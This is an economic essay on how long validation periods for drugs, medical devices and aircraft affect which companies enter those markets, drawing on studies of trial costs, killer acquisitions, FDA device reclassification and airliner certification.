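A small drug company's first asset is usually a patent. The company typically files before any human trial, because a rival might file first. The patent lasts 20 years from filing, so testing uses up much of its life. In the same IQVIA report, the median time from first patent filing to launch was 14.3 years for drugs that small companies originated and 15.1 years for the rest. That leaves the small companies' drugs about six years of protected sales, although US law can restore up to five years of the time lost, and later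 patents on the same drug may add more.

The company then raises money from venture investors in several rounds, each meant to pay for work up to the next important result. Phase 1 trials test for safety in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, usually in no more than a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and are normally the most expensive.

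Many small companies look for a larger partner before Phase 3. Under a licence, the large company pays a sum up front, further sums when the drug reaches agreed milestones, and a percentage of sales as a royalty. Some partners also share costs and profits. Alternatively, the large company buys the small one.

The large company's experience is one reason to make the deal at this point. Danzon, in *Economics of the Pharmaceutical Industry*, reports that having developed many drugs helps a company little in Phase 1 but significantly in Phases 2 and 3. Drugs developed in an alliance are also more likely to succeed in late trials, particularly if the licensee is large. The same pattern would appear if large companies chose better drugs, which they might.

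Cheaper capital does little to explain why a small company would give up most of a drug's sales. Suppose the late trials cost $100 million a year for four years. By the capitalised-cost formula, they cost about $513 million for a company that pays 12% for capital and about $481 million for one that pays 9%, a saving of only 6%. The greater difficulty for a small company is raising $400 million at all for a single project that may fail.

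### One company, two drugs

Protagonist Therapeutics began in 2001 as a spin-out from an Australian university, according to the University of Queensland's *'Life-changing' psoriasis pill gets FDA approval* (2026). Johnson & Johnson's investment arm took part in Protagonist's $14 million funding round in 2013, according to GEN's *Janssen, Protagonist Partner to Develop Oral IL-23R Antagonist Peptide for IBD*. In 2017, Johnson & Johnson licensed the company's first drug of a new type, a pill that blocks the same inflammatory signal as several injected antibodies.

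Johnson & Johnson's *Janssen Enters Into Worldwide Exclusive License and Collaboration Agreement With Protagonist Therapeutics* (2017) describes a deal for PTG-200, a bowel disease compound that had not yet entered human trials. Protagonist received $50 million that August, after the antitrust waiting period ended. In May 2019 the companies extended the agreement to second-generation compounds, which brought a $25 million payment (Protagonist Therapeutics, 2019). Scientists from both companies then discovered icotrokinra, the pill that reached the market.

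Protagonist ran the first human trial and Johnson & Johnson paid for everything after it. That included four Phase 3 trials with about 2,500 patients, according to MedCity News' *J&J Gets FDA Nod for Plaque Psoriasis Pill* (2026). The FDA approved the drug, now called Icotyde, on 18 March 2026, almost nine years after the first deal. Protagonist had earned $337.5 million in milestone payments by the end of 2025, according to Protagonist Therapeutics' *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026), and the approval brought another $50 million.

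Protagonist kept its other drug, rusfertide, for much longer. The company took this treatment for a rare blood cancer into Phase 3 before licensing it to Takeda, a large Japanese drug maker.

| | Icotyde | Rusfertide |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed to | Johnson & Johnson | Takeda |
| First deal | May 2017 | January 2024 |
| Stage at first deal | Before human trials | Phase 3 |
| Payment up front | $50 million | $300 million |
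| Who led Phase 3 | Johnson & Johnson | Protagonist |
| Royalty on sales | 6% to 10% | 14% to 29% |
| FDA approval | 18 March 2026 | 28 August 2026 |

Protagonist gets the rusfertide royalties because it gave up its half of the US profits in April 2026, for $200 million immediately and more on approval. Global Genes' *FDA Approves Takeda's PV Therapy* (2026) puts the payments triggered by approval at $275 million. Together with the original upfront payment and a $25 million milestone, these payments brought Protagonist's earnings from rusfertide to about $800 million by the time the FDA approved it, compared with roughly $400 million from Icotyde. Protagonist received more money and higher royalties for rusfertide because it had paid for more of the trials and would have lost much more if they had failed.

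Johnson & Johnson expects Icotyde's yearly sales to pass $5 billion at their peak. Protagonist's royalty averages 7.25% on the first $4 billion of yearly sales and is 10% on anything beyond that, so $5 billion of sales would bring it $390 million, or 7.8%. Johnson & Johnson would keep the rest, but would have to use it to recover the cost of the trials and pay for making and selling the drug.

### What a drug costs, and how much of it is time

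About 45% of the $2,558 million that DiMasi and colleagues estimated per approved drug is the cost of waiting. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market*, put the mean at $1.3 billion and the median at $985 million, also counting failures and the cost of capital at the same 10.5% rate of return. If the companies they studied spent money on a similar timetable, waiting accounts for about $600 million of their mean.

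Time's share of the total cost depends heavily on the assumed rate of return. Four of the studies that *R&D Costs of New Medicines* compares put that share at 33% to 51%. Most of the studies assumed returns of 10.5% to 14.4%, while one used 7%. Spending $1,395 million evenly over about ten and a half years gives DiMasi's total at a 10.5% return. At 7%, the total is about $2.1 billion, and time accounts for a third of it.

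Much of the dispute between the two teams is about data. DiMasi and colleagues relied on confidential figures volunteered by drug companies, which other researchers cannot check, as LSE's *Average cost of developing a new drug* points out. Wouters and colleagues used public figures, which they could find for only 63 of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. Small companies, which have to explain their spending to investors drug by drug, made most of those 63, and many of the drugs were for rare diseases or had won accelerated approval. Healthcare Economist notes that DiMasi's sample had 106 drugs and more large companies.

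Both results could therefore be roughly right for the companies they cover. Cost estimates vary as much by type of drug as by study. In the Wouters sample, the median cost ranged from $766 million for drugs that act on the nervous system to $2,772 million for cancer and immune drugs, which is more than DiMasi's average for all drugs.

The lower estimate covers only small companies that reached approval, and they probably chose projects they could afford to finish, so it does not show that small companies face a low barrier. Odouard and colleagues went further, counting the money that start-ups had raised and adding no return for waiting. Their median of $304 million helps a founder estimate how much cash to raise, but it is not comparable with a capitalised figure, which includes that return.

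### Research that avoids long trials

A long validation period can also change which drugs companies try to develop. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied this in cancer, where a company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer. Patients with advanced cancer die sooner, so a trial in that group takes less time. One trial in advanced prostate cancer took three years, while one in prostate cancer that had not spread took eighteen.

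In one economic model, long trials discourage companies because they use up patent life and because companies may discount distant profits more steeply than society would. Between 1973 and 2011, researchers ran about 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, where about 10% of patients survive five years, and about 6,000 for cancers that had not, where about 70% do. Across types and stages of cancer, a ten-percentage-point increase in the five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7% less research.

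Early cancers might attract less research for reasons other than trial length. Surgery often cures them, and patients who are doing well have less reason to join a trial. Blood cancers help test this because the FDA has long accepted changes in the blood or bone marrow as evidence that a drug works, so trials need not run much longer when patients live longer. Budish and colleagues found that research on these cancers did not fall as survival rose. Publicly funded trials also leaned less towards short projects than private ones did. Together these results make trial length a more convincing cause than medical need, though the comparison of blood cancers with others rests on a small number of diseases.

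The authors estimate that the missing research shortened the lives of Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 by a total of about 890,000 years. They assume that extra trials would have been as productive as existing ones, so this estimate is much less certain than the finding about where research goes.

Entrants should favour short tests more strongly than large companies do, because their capital costs more. A company that spends money at the start of a three-year wait has to earn back 1.43 times that amount at a 12% cost of capital and 1.31 times at 9%, a difference of 9%. Over eighteen years the multiples are 8.7 and 5.1, a difference of 72%. A small company can therefore hardly compete with a large one for a drug that takes two decades to prove, though it can for one that it can test quickly.

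### Buying a rival to close it

Small companies that depend on large ones to finish their drugs risk selling to a buyer that doesn't want the drug finished. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. Acquired projects were 23.4% less likely to continue when the buyer already had a drug for the same disease that worked in the same way than when it had no such drug.

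Companies abandon most drug projects, sometimes because they find a flaw. But flaws don't explain why buyers with a competing drug abandoned projects more often, since buyers without one would be equally likely to find them. The gap was widest where the buyer had few competitors and years left on its patent, and so had most to protect. An estimated 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions in the sample were "killer acquisitions", made to stop a future rival. Such deals also clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify the US antitrust authorities.

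The best-known example involved Synacthen, a drug already on sale abroad. Questcor had the only US medicine of its kind for infantile spasms, a severe form of epilepsy, and had raised the price enormously. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not bring it to market. Questcor's successor, Mallinckrodt, paid $100 million in 2017 to settle an antitrust complaint by the Federal Trade Commission.

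Large companies do not always shelve a new drug to protect an old one. Johnson & Johnson developed Icotyde, a psoriasis pill, while already selling two injected treatments for the disease, Stelara and Tremfya. Shelving the pill would have protected little, because Stelara had lost its patent protection and 41% of its sales within a year, and AbbVie was selling a strong competitor. This fits the pattern Cunningham and colleagues found.

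Shelving a drug does not always end its development. Eli Lilly developed xanomeline for Alzheimer's disease and left it unused for more than a decade, until a start-up called Karuna licensed it in 2012 and turned it into a schizophrenia treatment. Bristol Myers Squibb bought Karuna for $14 billion, and the FDA approved the drug in 2024 (Fierce Pharma, *For Bristol Myers Squibb's newly approved schizophrenia drug*, 2024). Karuna could do this because Lilly was willing to license the compound, which an owner that wants to keep a rival off the market has no reason to do.

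The net effect on innovation is hard to judge. If buyers close a promising project in 5% to 7% of purchases, patients lose those drugs. But investors fund start-ups partly because a large company might buy them, so a ban on all such purchases would probably leave fewer promising projects.

### Fee waivers and orphan drugs

In the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA charges about $4.7 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data. A company with fewer than 500 employees can ask the FDA to waive the fee on its first application. The waiver is worth about 0.3% of what DiMasi and colleagues estimate a company spends per approved drug. It helps a company that is short of cash in its last months before approval, but it is too small to affect how many companies enter.

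The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offers much more for drugs that treat diseases with fewer than 200,000 US patients. The first company to win approval gets seven years in which the FDA will not approve the same drug for the same disease from anyone else. The Act also removes the application fee and provides a tax credit, originally half the cost of the clinical trials and a quarter since 2018. A company with no revenue yet usually owes no tax, so it has to save the credit for later years, while an incumbent can use it at once.

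Yin (2008), in *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found that the Orphan Drug Act led to a lasting rise in new trials for the more common rare diseases. The effect was more limited for the rarest ones. A subsidy for trials does little when a disease has too few patients for sales to cover the remaining costs.

Small companies in particular use this route. More than half of the drugs they launched in 2018 had orphan status, and almost a quarter had won approval on a trial with no comparison group, according to DCAT's *Emerging Biopharma Companies*. Trials for rare diseases need fewer patients, so the sunk cost is smaller, as is the market. Large companies have followed. Of the 46 novel drugs approved in 2025, 23 had orphan status, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*. These figures don't separate the law's effect from that of better genetics, which has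 made rare diseases easier to understand since the 1980s.

Another incentive lets a small company raise money before its drug earns much. A company that wins approval for a drug for certain rare childhood diseases can receive a voucher for a faster review of any other drug, and it may sell the voucher. Bluebird bio sold one to argenx for $102 million in 2022 and another to Bristol Myers Squibb for $95 million in 2023. Vouchers bring cash only after approval, so they do not help a company that runs out of money in Phase 2. They also did not prevent Bluebird's own sale for $29 million.

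### Staying independent after approval

Some small companies sell their own drugs. Over the past decade, 176 of them launched 197 new drugs in the United States, according to the IQVIA Institute. Of those companies, 69 were still in business and had kept their drug. Larger companies had bought 58, and 21 had licensed the drug out. The remaining 28 had gone through other changes, and some of them had failed. Buyers paid more than $171 billion for companies that had already launched a drug.

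Of the small companies that reached a launch, 39% remained independent sellers. The share among all drug start-ups is far smaller, because most fail or sell their projects before launch.

The drug market is much more open to inventors than to companies that want to sell their own inventions. Drugs still need a long validation period, and companies that can pay for it still have an advantage. Small companies came back by selling their projects to established ones, which now pay for the expensive trials and collect most of the revenue. That arrangement works as long as several large companies compete to buy. A start-up has far less bargaining power if only one of them is interested in the disease its drug treats, and its most natural buyer may be the company with the most to lose from the drug.

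Protagonist could now try to work without a partner. It had $849.5 million in cash and securities in June 2026, according to Protagonist Therapeutics' *Protagonist Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results and Provides Corporate Update* (2026), and plans to start a Phase 2 trial of a second psoriasis pill, which it owns outright, in early 2027. But its chief executive, Dinesh Patel, said in January that the company had little interest in selling drugs itself, according to BioSpace's *Protagonist's First Approval Spells Trouble for Pharma's Immunology Heavyweights*.

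## Medical devices: what happened when approval rules were loosened

The 1962 drug law covered every new drug from the same date, so economists had to use Britain as a comparison. Medical devices allow a closer comparison, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types of device in some years and kept them unchanged for similar types.

Congress gave the FDA authority over devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield injured several thousand women. The agency puts every type of device into one of three classes:

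- Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors. Most makers only have to register their factory.
- Class II covers moderate risks. A maker usually has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which may take laboratory tests and perhaps a small clinical study. This shorter route is called 510(k).
- Class III covers devices that sustain life, such as pacemakers, and new kinds of device whose risks nobody knows yet. They normally need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

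*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) reports that about 2% of device types are in Class III, but that they account for a much larger share of spending. Rogers takes typical costs from a 2010 survey by Makower, Meer and Denend of 204 mostly young companies. The shorter route cost $24 million on average and delayed sales by ten months. Bringing a Class III device from concept to approval cost about $94 million, of which $75 million was spent on meeting the FDA's requirements. The companies reported these figures themselves and had an interest in showing that regulation was expensive.

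If the $19 million in other costs stayed the same, moving a device from Class III to Class II would cut the sunk cost from $94 million to $43 million. In Sutton's entry model, the market could then support about one and a half times as many firms.

### The first device of a kind

Carpenter's model predicts that a regulator will approve the first drug for a disease sooner than later ones. Ariel Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, found that pattern in drugs and the opposite in devices. The device study, later published as *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), covers 847 high-risk devices of 249 types that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007. The FDA took 18 months on average to approve them. The first device of a type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the first competitor to apply after its approval. When Stern excluded the first device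 of each type, the order of the remaining devices made no clear difference to review time.

Stern found that the first heart devices of a new type waited five to seven months longer for FDA approval than later ones, even when the type was a variation on a technology the agency knew well. For example, the FDA had been approving implantable defibrillators since the 1980s when it created a separate type in the late 1990s for versions with a second electrode in the heart. Using a technology that was new to the FDA added no measurable delay beyond this, which suggests that the wait isn't mainly due to reviewers needing time to understand new technology.

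Stern's preferred explanation is that nobody had settled what the application should contain. Drug trials follow a standard sequence of three phases, but the law allows many kinds of evidence for devices, and the FDA often decides what to require only after seeing an application. Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts, believed in 2002 that it was close to approval. The FDA asked for a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

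Between 2008 and 2010, the FDA published guidance on how it would judge two groups of stents (small mesh tubes that hold an artery open), heart valves, and devices that treat irregular heartbeats. Approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. For drug-coated stents, the average fell from 15.4 months to 8.8.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the delay itself. It includes only 15 approvals after guidance, and the FDA may have published guidance once it was already confident about a type of device. Stern also ended the main sample with 2007 submissions to avoid counting only the quick decisions among recent applications, but all of this guidance came later. The "after" group may therefore be missing some slow applications, which would exaggerate the improvement.

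When the approval standard is unclear, the first company has to pay to find out what the regulator requires, and its competitors then learn it for free. Among heart-device makers, Stern found that the share of companies short of money was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on how that shortage was defined.

The cost of capital explains little of this. If a company has already spent the $94 million, waiting another 7.2 months costs about $7.0 million at a 12% return and $5.2 million at 9%. A difference of less than $2 million would deter few start-ups. The risk of a demand like the one Acorn faced is a better explanation, because a large company can pay for another trial out of its other sales. Stern's comparison also does not rule out that small companies lack the research staff to open up a new field.

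### Moving device types to a lower class

Rogers studied what happened when the FDA, on its own initiative, moved whole types of device to a lower class. Twelve types went from Class III to Class II, including daily-wear soft contact lenses and some spinal implants. A larger group, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, went from Class II to Class I, mostly in 1996 and 1998.

Rogers compared the change in these types with the change in three groups of types that had not moved by then. The first group contained, for each type, the two types that never moved and had the most similar records over the previous five years. The second contained devices for similar conditions. For example, daily-wear contact lenses were compared with extended-wear ones, which stayed in Class III. The third contained types that the FDA moved only years later.

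This is better evidence of cause than the studies of the 1962 law. The changes came in different years, so a recession or a scientific slump could explain the result only if it had affected the right device types at the right times. The types that moved had followed the same trends as their matches for about ten years beforehand. Companies also had trouble predicting when a change would come. The FDA took ten years to announce the one for contact lenses, largely because the evidence for it was in manufacturers' confidential files.

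The table gives averages per device type per year, using the matched comparison, which Rogers prefers.

| | Class III to II: before | Estimated change | Class II to I: before | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (not significant) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | no data | no data |
| Companies submitting their first device of any type | 0.07 | +0.42 | no data | no data |
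| Companies with other devices submitting their first of this type | 0.28 | +1.38 | no data | no data |
| New companies patenting | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 (weak) | 0.21 | −0.43 (weak) |

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, the number of new devices roughly quadrupled. Some of these were probably products companies had already developed or were selling in Europe, because submissions jumped immediately. Patents rose gradually over several years, which suggests that companies also started new research.

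Companies with little FDA experience responded most. Submissions rose by about 850% among the least experienced quarter of firms and by about 50% among the most experienced. Patenting also grew most among the smallest firms, but Rogers had financial data only for publicly traded companies, so the patenting result leaves out most start-ups.

The looser rules brought in established device makers as well as new ones. The number of companies entering each device type rose about sixfold, from an average of 0.35 a year to an estimated 2.15. Companies that had never submitted a device made up 20% of entrants before the change and an estimated 23% afterwards. Both later figures come from adding the estimated changes to the earlier averages. Rogers did not measure market shares, so it is uncertain how far sales became less concentrated.

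Prices did not change detectably after moves to Class II, although only three device types had usable price data. After moves to Class I, insurers' payments for procedures that used the devices fell by about 27%. Rogers reports this as 32%, which is the change in logarithms. The fall was about 13% when professional medical coders, instead of an AI model, matched devices to procedures. Each price covers a whole procedure, so the price of the device itself may have fallen by a larger or smaller percentage.

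### Safety after the change

Rogers concludes that safety did not change systematically after devices moved to Class II, but the paper's table suggests it may have worsened. Reported hospitalisations rose significantly in the preferred comparison. They rose by similar amounts in the other two, but those estimates were too imprecise to be significant. More patients were probably using the devices, which would raise the number of injuries even if each device was as safe as before. Rogers could not check whether use had risen for Class III devices because too few of them matched a procedure in the insurance data.

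Harm reportedly fell by a large amount after devices moved to Class I, and Rogers attributes this to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, companies selling Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with FDA rules. When those rules were removed, companies lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Two findings support this account. Safety improved more at large companies, which have more to lose in court than small companies that can go bankrupt. And safety did not change when the FDA loosened the rules in 2015 for devices that had no such legal protection.

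In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier draft, Fiedler points to a problem with the injury data. The FDA's database began including reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, just as most of the moves to Class I began. Few reports existed before the change, so similar trends in those years are weak evidence of what would have happened later without it. The small number of early reports may also be why the estimated fall in hospitalisations is many times larger than the number reported beforehand. For the 15 device types with suitable data, Rogers found a similar decline after dividing injuries by the number of procedures, but that check uses the same database.

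In Rogers's estimates, the share of reports that involved serious harm also tended to rise when the FDA relaxed its rules for a newer device type and to fall when it did so for an older one. The estimated effect changed from a rise to a fall at an age of about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II and 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. The 30-year figure is only a rough guide because there were so few moves out of Class III.

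The FDA also chose to move device types out of Class III when it thought it understood their risks. Fiedler therefore doubts that the results for Class III apply to the devices that stayed there.

### Stents in Europe and the United States

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compares the markets for coronary stents, which stayed in Class III, in the United States and five large European countries from 2004 to 2013. Both regions required evidence of safety, but the FDA also required proof of effectiveness, usually from large randomised trials. In Europe, private certification companies checked the devices, and smaller trials were enough.

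| Coronary stents, 2004–2013 | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Makers selling in the region, average | 4 | 21 |
| Makers supplying a single hospital, average | 3 | 5 |
| Products on sale in the region, average | 11 | 39 |
| Patients in published trials before sale, median | 1,313 | 280 |
| Months in published trials before sale, median | 28 | 19 |

Four in five of the stents sold in Europe never reached the United States, and those that did arrived ten months later on average. The American market also had far fewer makers. The gap was much smaller within a hospital, where doctors choose which stent to use, because many of the European makers were minor. The stents that never reached the United States made up 23% of those that European doctors used. A maker entering the United States also has to build a sales network, so testing was not the only barrier.

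To estimate what the extra trials were worth, Grennan and Town looked at how European doctors responded to them. Some stents on sale in Europe were going through American trials at the time, and others were not. The quality of both groups was similarly uncertain at first. As the trials went on, doctors' use of the tested stents increased and became steadier. Use of the other stents did neither, which suggests that doctors learned from the trials and hardly at all from everyday use.

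Grennan and Town built a model in which doctors dislike uncertainty and each extra month of trials costs the maker $1.6 million and a month of sales. In the model, 12.5% of patients examined for blocked arteries would receive a stent if no stents had been tested, compared with 24% under European rules. The combined benefit to patients and makers was highest when trials ran at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, which was statistically indistinguishable from American practice. Europe could have increased this benefit by 3% to 7% by testing more, and it was already benefiting from American trials that it did not require.

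The model allows for delay and, in one version, for makers that give up because the trials cost too much. But the main estimates hold prices fixed, so they leave out any price increase from having fewer competitors, as well as inventions that companies never begin because of the expected cost. Both omissions make long trials look better. Better tracking of patients after a sale could make shorter trials acceptable. In the extreme case, where doctors learned as much from tracking as from a trial and it cost nothing, the benefit would rise by 15% to 18%.

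These results are compatible with Rogers's. Doctors learn something from a trial of a new stent that they cannot find out otherwise, while another full approval for a type of device with a thirty-year record mostly adds cost.

Neither study measures the effect of tightening rules, as the European Union has done for devices since 2017. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, reports that until recently, the evidence that the resulting delays reduced innovation came largely from manufacturers' accounts. It describes a new economic model in which three more years of patent protection for the riskiest devices would raise development work aimed at Europe by about 13%. That figure is calculated from assumptions about how companies behave rather than measured.

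### Harm to people who never used the product

A faulty stent injures the patient who received it, and the doctor who recommended it wanted it to work. Grennan and Town could therefore infer the value of testing from doctors' choices. The same method would undervalue testing for a product that endangers strangers, because buyers have less reason to pay for other people's safety. A careful maker of such a product would also gain less in sales. For example, a passenger may choose a driverless taxi for its price and comfort, and the pedestrians it might hit have no say in that choice.

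Lawsuits are also a less dependable substitute for testing when harm spreads widely. Liability works only if injured people can identify the product that harmed them and its maker can pay. Small device companies already avoid part of their liability through bankruptcy. If a failure injured many thousands of people at once, the damages could exceed even a large company's assets, so the prospect of paying them would not deter the company in proportion to the harm.

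The FDA could relax its rules for older devices because they had failed one patient at a time, which left a record of where the risks were. A product whose worst failure is rare but very large might have a clean record for years and still be dangerous. Makers may also replace a product so often that no version is on sale long enough to build up such a record. Regulators can't use Rogers's 30-year threshold to decide when to relax the rules for products like these.

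## Aircraft: certification, the two large airliner makers and the air taxi start-ups

A failed airliner, unlike a failed stent, can kill hundreds of people at once, including people on the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs in the United States by issuing type certificates, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same in the European Union.

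The market for large airliners is also very concentrated. Airbus delivered 793 airliners in 2025 and Boeing 600, and no other company builds aircraft with more than 150 seats in comparable numbers. Counting only those two, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.51. Certification probably explains only part of this concentration.

### From application to foreign approval

A new design goes through roughly six steps:

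1. The maker and the authority agree on the rules. An airliner normally has to meet the standards in force on the day its maker applies, plus special conditions for features that the standards did not foresee. The application lasts five years for an airliner and three for most other aircraft, according to eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. A maker that runs over has to apply again or ask for an extension, and either way it may have to meet newer rules.
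2. They agree how the maker will demonstrate compliance with each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test, ground test or flight.
3. The maker does that work and submits the results. Engineers bend a wing until it breaks, for example, and fire dead birds into a running engine.
4. The authority's own pilots fly the aircraft. The FAA calls its permission for these flights a type inspection authorization.
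5. The authority approves the factory. A production certificate confirms that the maker can build each copy to match the approved design.
6. Foreign authorities accept the certificate or review the design themselves. The FAA and EASA accept much of each other's work under a formal agreement.

The whole process takes five to ten years, according to AirlineFYI's *How Aircraft Are Certified*, while Bentley (2025) estimates that developing a new type takes up to five. Boeing applied for the 787's certificate in 2003 and received it in 2011. Lobner points out in *How Long Does it Take to Certify a Commercial Airliner?* that even the final stage varies widely in length.

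| Aircraft | Maker | First flight | Type certificate | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX 8 (changed design) | Boeing | January 2016 | March 2017 | 13 |
| A350-900 | Airbus | June 2013 | September 2014 | 15 |
| 787-8 | Boeing | December 2009 | August 2011 | 20 |
| C Series CS100 | Bombardier | September 2013 | December 2015 | 27 |
| C919 | COMAC | May 2017 | September 2022 | 65 |
| SpaceJet | Mitsubishi | November 2015 | None | Cancelled after 87 |

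The two established makers, Airbus and Boeing, were faster than all three challengers, partly because they are skilled at dealing with the authority and partly because their aircraft tend to be more finished by the first flight. The table doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

An aircraft maker has already spent most of its development money by the first flight. If it has spent $5 billion, each further year before the first sale adds about $640 million in forgone returns at a 12% cost of capital, or about $420 million at 8%, not counting the cost of testing.

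### Why there are only two

The United States has issued type certificates since 1927 and for decades had several makers of large airliners, so the existence of certification cannot explain why their number later fell. Stricter and costlier certification could have contributed, but Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas failed after approval, when they had to sell enough aircraft to recover their costs. Their competing wide-body aircraft, the L-1011 TriStar and the DC-10, were certified within nine months of each other in 1971 and 1972. Lockheed built 250 TriStars, lost about $2.5 billion and left the civil market in the 1980s, and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997.

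Development cost is the most obvious alternative explanation for there being only two large airliner makers. A new large airliner costs $10 billion or more to develop, and the maker would do much of the testing even without a regulator, since airlines would not buy an untested aircraft. In the entry model, if the market could support 2.5 firms before rounding down, the sunk cost would have to fall by about 31% to make room for a third firm. Testing done only to satisfy regulators probably does not make up that much of the sunk cost.

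Newcomers are also at a disadvantage in production, because workers get faster as they build more copies of an aircraft. A common rule of thumb in the industry is that labour per aircraft falls by about 20% each time total output doubles. At that rate, a newcomer's 100th aircraft takes 2.1 times as much labour as an established maker's 1,000th.

In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), C. Lanier Benkard used Lockheed's records for the TriStar to show that the company also lost experience, at a rate of almost 40% a year. When output fell, labour per aircraft rose again. If that rate holds generally, an established maker's advantage depends on how many aircraft it has built recently, and a newcomer cannot catch up by building slowly for many years. At that rate, a maker that builds 500 aircraft a year keeps a stock of experience equal to about 1,250 aircraft, while one that builds 40 a year never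 gets past about 100.

In *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (2004), Benkard modeled firms that enter, leave, set prices and learn from production. The model reproduced two odd features of the industry: high concentration, and long periods in which makers sell below the cost of building the next aircraft because each sale makes later ones cheaper to build. Benkard also found that the market's benefit to society was only about 10% below what a perfect planner could achieve, and that a legal limit on concentration would have made things worse. The model produces a market with few firms without a separate barrier from certification, which is some evidence that certification is not the main cause of concentration. But the model treats the sunk cost of entry as a single sum, which would include any certification costs.

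Airlines add to the concentration by preferring fleets of one aircraft family, which lets them share pilots, spare parts and mechanics. Southwest, for instance, flies only 737s. Airlines prefer this partly because of safety rules. US pilots need a separate qualification, called a type rating, for each type of large aircraft, so an airline that buys from a new maker has to retrain its pilots.

State support has had the opposite effect, creating makers that private investors would probably not have funded. European governments gave Airbus loans that it repaid only as aircraft sold. In disputes at the World Trade Organization, the US government put the improper support for Airbus at $18 billion, while a panel found that Boeing had received at least $5.3 billion. Without that money, the market might well have had only one maker.

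### Three challengers from 2008

In 2008 three companies outside the pair started new jet programmes, under similar rules and in the same world market. Their results differed widely.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries launched a regional jet that it later called the SpaceJet, Japan's first airliner since the 1960s, and planned to deliver it in 2013. It postponed delivery six times. In early 2017 it announced that it was redesigning the electrical systems and moving the electronics bays to meet the latest certification requirements. It froze the programme in 2020 and cancelled it in February 2023, having spent about ¥1 trillion ($7.6 billion).

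Mitsubishi's cancelled regional jet is the best example of certification as a barrier to entry. Mitsubishi already built the wings of the Boeing 787, so it had the engineers and the factories. When it cancelled the jet, it admitted that it had not understood how complex certification was. Japan's aviation authority also had little recent experience, so the two had to work out together what the rules required. Mitsubishi gave other reasons too. US pilots' contracts limit the weight and number of seats of regional jets, and the main version was too heavy for the US, the largest market. The pandemic had also cut demand.

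Bombardier, a Canadian company that had already certified business and regional jets, launched the C Series, an airliner for 100 to 150 passengers. It expected to spend about $3.5 billion but spent $5.4 billion. The aircraft received its Canadian certificate in December 2015, two years later than planned. By then the company was short of cash. The province of Quebec paid $1 billion for 49.5% of the programme.

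Bombardier still struggled after the C Series was approved. Airbus and Boeing had announced new engines for their existing narrow-body aircraft, and in January 2016 United Airlines chose 737s at a steep discount. When Delta ordered 75 C Series jets that April, Boeing complained to the US government that Bombardier was charging $19.6 million for an aircraft that cost $33.2 million to build. Benkard's model predicts that any maker will sell early aircraft below cost, but the US Department of Commerce imposed duties of almost 300%. The US International Trade Commission struck them down in January 2018. By then Bombardier had agreed to give Airbus a majority stake in the programme for no cash. Bombardier sold its remaining stake in 2020 for $591 million, and Airbus now sells the aircraft as the A220.

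So a new entrant's technically successful aircraft became a product of one of the two incumbents. Certification took time and money that Bombardier badly needed, but the losses on each early aircraft came after certification, and a shorter validation period would not have prevented them.

The C919, made by China's state-owned COMAC, competes directly with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. China's aviation regulator certified it in September 2022, more than five years after its first flight, and China Eastern Airlines carried the first passengers in May 2023. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2020 that COMAC had received $49 billion to $72 billion in state-related support. That estimate covers the whole company, including a smaller jet, but a fraction of it would have paid for both Bombardier's and Mitsubishi's programmes.

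The Chinese government funded COMAC through certification and guaranteed it customers afterwards, with Chinese airlines placing most of the orders. COMAC is still waiting for European approval, which EASA's director said in April 2025 would take another three to six years. But production has probably limited the company more than certification has. It planned to deliver 75 aircraft in 2025 and delivered about 15. At that pace, the forgetting effect Benkard described, in which manufacturers lose production experience over time, would keep its labour costs high for years.

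### Changing an approved design

A company that already holds a type certificate can ask the FAA to amend it to cover a design change. The FAA's *Amended Type Certificate* explains that the amended certificate approves the change and its effect on the original design. The maker therefore does not have to prove the whole aircraft safe again.

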